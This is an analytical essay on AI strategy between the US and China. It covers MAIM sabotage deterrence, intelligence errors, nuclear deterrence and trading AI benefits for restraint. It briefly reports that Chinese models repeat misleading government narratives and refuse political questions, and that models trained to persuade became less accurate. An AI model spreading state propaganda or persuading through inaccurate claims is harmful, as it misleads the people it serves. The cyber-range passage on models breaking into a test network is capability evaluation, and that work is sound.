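A state that is falling behind does not have to choose between war and waiting. In the example, suppose that sabotage costs the rival 0.05 and has an even chance of keeping its later odds at 0.6, which would make the second period worth 0.5. Sabotage is then worth

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.05 = 1.2$$

This beats both war, at 1.1, and waiting, at 1.0.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They expect a great power to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival controls the system. It would therefore try to disable the project before completion, perhaps by interfering with training runs and, if that failed, by physically damaging data centres.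 They argue that no power would dare to bid openly for dominance, because each would expect this response.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It reverses the entente strategy, because the state that is behind deters the leader, and the leader has to hold back. The paper also recommends staying competitive in AI and keeping advanced chips away from dangerous users, so it does not propose that the United States give up its advantages.

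The theory predicts that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans for it. It also recommends that they make the resulting standoff as stable as possible, for example by agreeing on ways to verify what each side is doing and by putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

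| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgements. Delaney finds none of the three claims implausible, but the whole sequence is unlikely because all three must hold. Beijing could not rely on a one in four chance for protection, though the chance is still too high for Washington to ignore.

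### Detection, red lines and escalation

Under MAIM, each government has to work out how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides, because a better algorithm may matter just as much and satellites can't photograph it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for roughly this reason. AI development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice and leaders to respond.

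Errors in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Suppose that a rival really is sprinting in 5 percent of years. If intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real sprints and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years, the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

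$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

These numbers are invented and probably overstate the agencies' accuracy. Even at that accuracy, a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Better spying would reduce the errors, but an agent who can see how near a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods. The laboratory's government therefore cannot tell whether the spy is there to keep the peace or to help a rival build superintelligence first.

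Another common objection, which Wildeford also raises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that there is no clear red line. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and Delaney describes how the United States could keep adding compute in steps each too small to justify an attack. A reasonable reply is that unclear limits can still deter. Russia, for example, is restrained by not knowing exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would get one of its aircraft shot down. China could also make its limits known by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

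RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks compute is still so concentrated that an attacker could do a lot of damage. Both could be right, since wrecking a few large sites might delay a project by months without ending it, and MAIM works only if the delay is long enough to matter. The leading country could also move its work into hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations.

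Mazarr's more serious criticism concerns the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because both governments would be watching for a threshold that neither could define.

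*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics by stressing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could make this less dangerous. This is a good defence of the measures but a weaker defence of the claim that deterrence is the best option, because a government can prepare for sabotage without relying mainly on the threat of it to keep the peace.

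Mazarr proposes that the United States and China first formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each side would back this up with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and defences that would let its networks and infrastructure survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' new weapons. Such defences are useful whichever theory of China's intentions is right, and they threaten nobody. But a promise not to attack has the same weakness as any promise between rivals whose relative strength is changing.

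Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so there will be no moment at which one side is about to gain everything. In the two-period example, the rival's odds would then never drop far enough at once to justify a war. He concedes that leaders might believe otherwise but finds little sign of this so far, since most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

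The two approaches give opposite advice about security. Delaney points out that anyone who wanted MAIM to work would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories, so that China could see what they were doing and interfere without using missiles. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want much tighter security to keep models from being stolen. That would leave a frightened rival with fewer nonviolent ways to slow American AI.

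### From a strong model to usable power

An AI lead can deter or provoke a rival only to the extent that better models make a country stronger. Recent evidence on this comes from Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for its offices, network management and laboratories. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

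AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded 12 times out of 12, had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on earlier networks.

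| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no AI responding to alarms. AISI switched off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services.

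AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the versions on public sale. This matters a good deal for estimating the danger from criminals, but less in a contest between states, because an intelligence service would presumably use a model without those safeguards. The absence of human defenders in the tests is a more important limitation, since a military network has people watching it. On the other hand, AISI says the models might have performed better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

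Tests on real software and hardware show a similar improvement, but to a lower level. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate at finding and exploiting unknown flaws rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular rates as elite, which are probably the closest to what an attack on a well-protected military system would require.

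Breaking into a network is only part of a military operation. The attacker has to keep its access until a crisis begins, which may take years, and then disable something important at the right moment. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that if both sides suspect hackers have compromised their systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation such as an amphibious landing will work, which may make both a little less willing to start one. But if only one side could clean its own networks while disabling its enemy's, it would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a time.

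Documented military use of AI gives only modest support to the idea that the side with the best model wins. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon also credits drones with helping Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted some drones with software that follows a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These small programs run on cheap chips and depend much more on factories and rapid practice at the front than on frontier models. The Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models show that it wants frontier AI too, but not that such models bring success in battle.

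Like Bauschard, Fearon expects a clever drone design to change little until factories and armed forces have caught up with it. He adds that this is slow because each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree and keep useful information to themselves. He concludes that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more productive, and that this depends more on government and society than on the AI.

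RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon, in which the race to build AGI is separate from the races to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy. A country could therefore lead in models and still be behind in military power from AI. RAND also subtracts the harm from accidents and misuse when judging AI's value.

The strongest counterargument is that future AI may run factories as well as design weapons, which would shorten the delays Fearon describes. For now, the evidence supports only a possible advantage in capabilities that require steel, explosives and trained people. It supports a real and growing advantage in hacking, but hacking is the hardest capability to show a rival without losing it.

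### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both suggest that much better AI might overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. If they are right, a lead in AI could eventually let its holder dictate terms even to China or Russia. That prospect would also give those countries a strong reason to act before the lead grew that large.

Fearon thinks they are probably wrong. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Despite its superiority of every other kind, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

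He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger opponent. China might well care more about Taiwan than the United States does, and an American lead in AI would do little to change that.

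To escape from this, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's weapons in a single surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. The arithmetic of a surprise attack is very demanding. If the enemy has $n$ weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability $d$, the chance of destroying all of them is

$$d^n$$

An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 weapons has about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent raises the chance of destroying them all to 74 percent, which leaves the attacker with roughly a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

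Weapons share communications and a chain of command, so hacking those might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks and could disconnect it more thoroughly. The effects of such an attack would also be temporary unless the attacker followed it with bombs or overthrew the government. Delaney similarly thinks that even an attack by an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

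Fearon's best argument is that nobody could rehearse the attack. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, against an enemy that was moving its launchers and deploying decoys. An AI could simulate the attack, but only by using assumptions that nobody could check. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

Missile defence is harder still, because the attacker can add decoys, make its missiles change course unpredictably or deliver weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where American ships could not hunt them.

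One can always imagine an AI powerful enough to defeat each of these countermeasures. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five most pressing problems. The assumption that AI could do anything physics allows cannot guide policy, because it would justify any precaution. Aschenbrenner's sensors and interceptors are less fanciful, but he says much less about what China would do while the United States built them.

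AI could still weaken deterrence without abolishing it. A state that expected to destroy most of its enemy's weapons and intercept many of the rest might take greater risks in a crisis. Its enemy might fear such a strike and consider launching early. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about this kind of mutual fear during a crisis or the early days of a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so the belief that a disarming strike is possible could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

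Nuclear weapons also weaken the case for preventive attack. They make a war now more destructive and limit how far a rival's position can decline later, and in the two-period example both effects favour waiting. They do much less to discourage cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, because nobody would believe a threat to answer a damaged power cable with a nuclear strike.

A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent can also build more weapons, as Russia already has. Fearon believes that worries about American missile defence, and America's withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Those defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack. China could similarly respond to American AI weapons years before any of them worked.

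## Can AI benefits buy restraint or political reform?

Offering China the benefits of AI is the less dangerous half of the entente strategy. China could respond to American AI weapons by building more warheads, but it has no comparable reason to fear an offer of better medicines. The strategy's supporters hope these benefits will persuade China both to show restraint abroad, such as by leaving Taiwan alone, and to reform its political system. Governments have sometimes agreed to restraint in exchange for benefits, but it is much harder to find a ruler who gave up power in return for them.

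### When a reward works

A government will change its behaviour for a reward only if it cannot easily get the reward elsewhere and its decision-makers value the reward more than what they give up. The side making the offer must also be able to stop supplying the reward if the other side breaks the deal.

Every government would want a cure for a common cancer, but it would be hard to withhold from a rival. Other laboratories can copy a drug once they know its structure, and few democratic leaders would want to defend letting Chinese patients die over a dispute about the South China Sea.

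In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei described an offer that would be easier to withdraw. An American company would keep its model in its own data centres and rent access to Chinese users developing drugs or cheaper energy. It would block requests for help with hydrogen bombs or with finding nuclear submarines. If Beijing broke the deal, the company could end access immediately.

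However, Chinese laboratories could use the rented model to train their own. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth and Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic was shutting down accounts linked to such copying "on the order of millions of accounts per week". That figure comes from Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, who was arguing for tighter controls. If it is roughly right, selling access openly would give China more of the model outputs it needs to build its own models and stop buying access. Anthropic has moved away from Amodei's suggestion. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate.

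Even without copying, China would probably develop many of the same goods later, so the offer is worth only the head start it gives. In July 2026, Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months, and thought it would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation.

An invented example shows why a head start might secure restraint but not reform. Suppose that a ruler values each year in office at 1 and expects 15 more. A package of AI goods is worth 0.2 to the ruler for every year it arrives early. Leaving a neighbour alone means giving up ambitions worth 0.3. Political reform adds a 30 percent chance of losing office straight away, an expected loss of $0.3 \times 15 = 4.5$.

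| Head start | Value if delivery is certain | Value if delivery is 70% likely | Enough for restraint (0.3)? | Enough for reform (4.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.05 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 9 months | 0.15 | 0.11 | No | No |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.28 | Only if delivery is certain | No |
| 15 years | 3.00 | 2.10 | Yes | No |

The leading country could repeat the offer with each new batch of goods, and enough batches might together outweigh what a ruler would lose by reforming. But a ruler who lost office in the first year would not receive the later batches. The ruler's loss from restraint could also be far greater than 0.3. Beijing would lose fairly little by postponing an invasion of Taiwan, but permanently renouncing its claim to the island might threaten the leadership almost as much as an election would.

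One possible exception is medicine that rulers want for themselves. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. Leaders would greatly value a drug that added decades to their lives. But they would presumably value those decades more in office than out of it, so the drug would be a better inducement to restraint than to reform that might remove them from office.

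### The assurance dilemma

The entente strategy pairs its reward with a threat, so a Chinese leader would also have to believe that complying would end the threat. The political scientist Reid Pauly studies this problem in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and in a later book, *The Art of Coercion*. In the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), Pauly notes that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count. Stronger states in general have succeeded at compellence in 36 percent of cases.

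Pauly's explanation is the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. A target may also doubt the promise because the other side has several demands but only one punishment, because some other country or faction could punish it anyway, or because a concession would reveal new misdeeds and invite new demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that the credibility of assurances depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. An overwhelming lead in AI would give a state that power but would not give it a reputation for restraint.

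South Africa is the closest precedent for asking a government to be both peaceful and democratic. In the 1970s and 1980s, other countries pressed it both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because the sanctions over apartheid would continue. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Pauly attributes the dismantling to the white government's wish not to hand the weapons to a Black-majority government.

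Foreign governments could not use their sanctions against apartheid to secure nuclear restraint as well, because South Africa's rulers expected to remain under pressure until they lost power. This does not mean that those governments were wrong to oppose apartheid. Corr's plan would put Beijing in a position similar to that of South Africa's rulers, since it would receive the goods in return for peace and then face a campaign against censorship.

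Autocrats themselves cite Libya. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme after months of reassurance from Washington and London. Eight years later American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, quotes a 2018 North Korean editorial whose lesson from Libya was that compromise with imperialists is "essentially a death sentence".

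Yet assurances can still work. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's fall. The Obama administration had made clear that it was negotiating over the nuclear programme and not over Iran's missiles or foreign policy, and it separated the nuclear sanctions from the others. President Trump reimposed the nuclear sanctions in 2018, which made later American promises less credible. Pauly also argues that President Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more in 1962 than his secret offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey, because Khrushchev was preparing to settle for the pledge alone.

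Pauly recommends tying each demand to its own punishment and, where necessary, dropping the most ambitious demand, such as regime change. For AI, that would mean separate bargains about Taiwan and AI safety, with no hint that either was a step towards ending one-party rule. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly adds that compellence can undermine deterrence. If Beijing thought the party's enemies would keep up the pressure whatever China did, it would have less reason to leave Taiwan alone.

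The strongest evidence against this view also comes from Iran. In 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. A severe enough threat can evidently produce some restraint without a promise in return. But Iran moved other parts of the programme underground, and a government that hides some of what it is doing is a poor partner for a deal about software.

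### Atoms for Peace

Amodei's model for sharing AI's benefits is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered other countries research reactors, training and nuclear fuel. In return, they promised not to make weapons with the help and accepted checks on how they used it. Eisenhower also proposed the body that became the International Atomic Energy Agency.

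The terms of nuclear help concerned weapons, not forms of government. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers used this help to strengthen ties with friendly countries, including democracies, and that norms against proliferation explain very little about who received it. The United States also helped the Shah's Iran, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. The Shah remained an autocrat, and the revolutionary government that replaced him in 1979 inherited an American research reactor.

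Researchers disagree about whether programmes like this at least encouraged nuclear restraint. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

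Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors instead of agreements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Miller recorded whether each country had a reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons in each year from 1954 to 2000.

| Situation | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
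| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| Operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which may help explain why the last row looks bad for nuclear energy. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 percent higher for countries with reactors than for others, a difference that could be due to chance. An industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued a weapon.

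All of these results rest on too few events to settle the matter. Miller's percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes over the whole period, of which one began in a country with a working power reactor and four in countries with a reactor working or under construction. Leaving out just Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, considerably weakens the apparent link.

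The two findings may also be compatible, because they concern different kinds of help. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor, so they may have gained knowledge without coming to depend on anyone. A country that runs reactors usually has to import fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Nearly all the fuel makers belonged to a group that required inspections of what they sold. Miller argues that dependence on imported fuel made sanctions more painful, and that a public energy programme gave foreign spies and inspectors more to watch.

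If that is right, AI is better sold as a service that the buyer must keep coming back for. Renting China computing time would be more like supplying reactor fuel, while giving it a model's weights or training its engineers would be more like the help that worried Fuhrmann. But a country may be able to develop its own AI by asking a model questions, and imported fuel offers no similar way to build a fuel industry.

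### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. It proposes that member states make three linked commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits, which might include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash, would compensate members for the cost of the safety rules.

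A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of AI hardware and software. But O'Keefe points out that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. The benefits would have to stop being useful to a state once it defected. Amodei makes the same distinction in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that a supplier can instantly cut off remote access to chips, but a country that owns enough of them can produce "model after model".

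The analogy with uranium is also loose, as O'Keefe admits. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, while AI chips have an enormous number, so being denied chips does most countries more harm. That gives the coalition leverage, but it also gives every excluded country a good reason to build its own supply.

O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and points out that the dangers of AI cross political systems. This openness is the most useful part of the proposal for dealing with China, because Beijing could join without changing its political system. It would have to accept inspections and safety rules, which it might want for its own protection. A coalition that also required elections would lose that advantage and gain little, since the countries most in need of safety rules would stay out.

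### Rewards for reform in Europe and China

The European Union has had the most success in using rewards to encourage political reform. In 1993 it announced that new members would need stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and protection for minorities. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. Membership was very valuable to these countries, they could not get it anywhere else, and the EU could withhold it until they complied. The promise was also believable, because earlier applicants had complied and joined.

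Even so, the offer of EU membership did not persuade every ruler. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to begin negotiations because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, governed undemocratically. Mečiar did not reform, but Slovak voters replaced his coalition in 1998, and the next government made the changes and took the country into the EU. *Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (2003), by Frank Schimmelfennig, Stefan Engert and Heiko Knobel, compared Slovakia with Latvia and Turkey. It concluded that the offer worked when complying did the government little political harm, and failed when complying threatened its hold on power.

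Turkey abolished the death penalty and expanded Kurdish language rights while EU membership looked possible, but reform slowed after French and German leaders began to oppose its entry. The EU had already lost much of its leverage over Hungary by admitting it when Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and the independent media after 2010.

China resembles the less favourable cases in this record. No available reward is as large as EU membership, and the political damage from reform would fall entirely on the party's leaders. Slovak reform also depended on voters being able to elect a different government to secure membership. Chinese citizens might want AI's benefits just as much, but they cannot vote out their government to get them.

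In 1993 President Clinton tried an explicit bargain with Beijing, making China's normal trading status depend on progress in human rights. China conceded little, American businesses wanted the trade, and Clinton dropped the condition a year later. A country's threat to withhold a benefit is weak when its own companies would lose money, and chipmakers such as Nvidia now have a similar interest in selling to China.

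After that, American leaders hoped that trade without conditions would liberalise China. Congress made China's normal trading status permanent in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. China became much richer but remained a one-party state, as Amodei concedes.

This is partly because the theory was weaker than it looked. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, but *Income and Democracy* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared, compared countries with their own past and found that growing richer did not make them more democratic. Something else in a country's history seems to have produced both wealth and democracy.

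The party also gave the people expected to demand reform a reason not to. It admitted private entrepreneurs as members from the early 2000s. The political scientist Kellee Tsai found in *Capitalism without Democracy* (2007) that most of the entrepreneurs she studied were not pressing for democracy and worked around bad rules with the help of local officials. The party could take credit for growth too, and a government that secured AI-designed drugs and faster growth could do the same.

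Amodei's hope that better health and education will weaken support for authoritarian leaders resembles the reasoning behind the trade policy. He may prove right over generations, but a government that received these benefits in exchange for peace would have decades to adapt.

### An uncensored internet in Beijing

If rulers will not trade reform for AI benefits, democracies might still help citizens demand it by getting information past the censors. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from an experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang. They gave university students in Beijing free access to tools for getting round China's internet restrictions and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months.

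Some students received only the access. Others also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including newsletters about its contents and small payments for answering quiz questions that were easier for those who had read it. A control group received neither.

About half of the students who received only access never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Students who were also encouraged to read foreign news did so, and kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that the Chinese government censors, trusted the government less, and became more pessimistic about the economy.

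The result gives reasons for both hope and doubt about Amodei's plan. Censorship had evidently kept students from discovering that they valued foreign news, and a few months of prompting was enough to change this. But the students told their roommates only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculated that with so little demand and sharing, China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access. The experiment also measured changes in attitudes and intentions, and no one has shown that these would lead to an organised movement.

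AI could supply the encouragement cheaply. A chatbot can answer each person's own questions, in good Chinese, for as long as they want to talk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations shifted opinions, most of all when the chatbot made many factual claims. Training the models to persuade made them more persuasive but less accurate. A separate study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), found that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points, and American voters by less.

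Participants in these experiments lived in free countries and were paid to talk to a chatbot. A Chinese student would first have to find a banned chatbot, want to use it and accept the risk. Most of the students in Beijing did not get past these steps. A campaign that used chatbots trained to persuade might also spread falsehoods, which censors would be eager to publicise.

Beijing has the same technology, and Chinese citizens use it legally. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) that Chinese models were much more likely than foreign ones to refuse questions about Chinese politics. A chatbot can also leave something out of a smooth answer, without the visible gap that a search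 engine leaves when it blocks a page.

Skilled users can remove some of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer censored questions. A Chinese citizen could in principle run such a model privately. Amodei doubts this would matter much, asking the ChinaTalk interviewer whether "a flash drive with some model weights on it" helps anyone resist an autocracy. He thinks political effects come from systems that operate at scale, and the state has the biggest computing clusters. This argument weakens his earlier hope of putting an AI dissident in every pocket, unless democracies could run that service at scale inside China.

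### Would Beijing call it aggression?

The Chinese leadership has already described foreign efforts to promote political reform as a threat. A 2013 party directive known as Document No. 9 listed the promotion of Western constitutional democracy and Western ideas of journalism among the dangers that officials had to resist. At a meeting in 2022, Xi told neighbouring governments to guard against foreign attempts to start "colour revolutions", popular uprisings like those that removed several post-Soviet governments.

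Many people outside China would reject the comparison between a news service and an attack, but the bargain depends on Beijing's view. China's leaders would wonder why they should give up force when their opponents were giving up nothing comparable.

Democracies could promise to leave Chinese censorship alone in return for restraint abroad. Beijing might believe the promise, because it could see whether the channels had closed. But this would mean abandoning the Chinese citizens whom the strategy is partly meant to help. Democracies could instead keep broadcasting and not present reform as a stage of the same plan. This seems the better choice. Democracies broadcast to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and Moscow jammed the broadcasts but still wanted arms agreements and signed them.

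The United States is currently doing little to pursue the campaign. In March 2025, President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, the existing American services for audiences in China.

### What AI chips have bought since 2025

Governments have been trading AI goods for some time, and the terms show what they can get in return. The Biden administration's last chip rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers with different limits. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some form of tiers and using chips "to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The United States went on to make roughly such deals, but without the tiers.

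The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were the largest early customers. In May 2025 Trump announced plans for huge data centres in both countries using American chips. The Gulf states promised to invest in the United States and to guard against the chips reaching China. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, supported such partnerships provided that neither country overtook the American lead in compute. Both countries are monarchies, and none of the announced terms required them to change their system of government.

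The clearest case of AI goods changing a foreign actor's behaviour involves the Emirati company G42. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese firms, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 could replace the suppliers it gave up, and the UAE's rulers did not have to give up any authority.

China itself received chips in exchange for minerals and money. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August the U.S. government arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. The magnet deal comes closest to a political bargain, but China was also using its rare earths as leverage.

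Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but the government did not want to depend on them. A wary government will refuse an inducement that creates dependence, because the dependence gives leverage to the side offering it.

| Recipient | AI goods | What the United States received |
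|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Chips and data centres | Investment and safeguards against diversion to China |
| China, July to August 2025 | H20 chips | Rare-earth magnets and a share of revenue |
| China, December 2025 | Permission to buy H200 chips | A larger share of revenue |

The American AI export programme, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, follows the same pattern. It supports companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. Buyers have to satisfy export and security rules, but the order does not require them to hold elections. The programme's stated purpose is to spread American technology and reduce dependence on rivals.

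The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) is more hopeful, celebrating Israel and Qatar's decisions to join the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. The two governments have no diplomatic relations, yet both wanted what the framework offered. However, joining required very little of them, and neither had to recognise the other or change its policy towards Gaza. This is a reasonable example of using AI benefits to secure alignment on supply chains, but it would be a stretch to say that they secured peace.

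These terms can also change quickly. Seth and Chow report that by July 2026 Congress was preparing new limits on the chips and chipmaking tools that China could buy. A Chinese leader who had made a lasting concession in return for chips would have seen American policy reverse several times in 18 months. Pauly suspects that democracies generally find it harder to reassure other states, because elections and divided government make their promises less certain.

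### What China can offer instead

China's open-weight models weaken the offer both to China and to other countries. The Chinese government already has models close to the frontier and does not need permission to use them. Other countries can use these models instead of joining the coalition on its political terms, and a government that can download a decent model for free is unlikely to change its electoral law for a slightly better one. Anthropic compares the models' appeal to that of Huawei's equipment, which was cheap and "good enough".

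A country that can download a model's weights for free still needs chips to run millions of copies. If AI's greatest benefits come from large numbers of agents working on science at once, a country with little compute will get only a small part of them. Computing time is therefore more useful for bargaining than the models are. A supplier can meter it, monitor it for military use and switch it off, but will keep this advantage only while chips are scarce.

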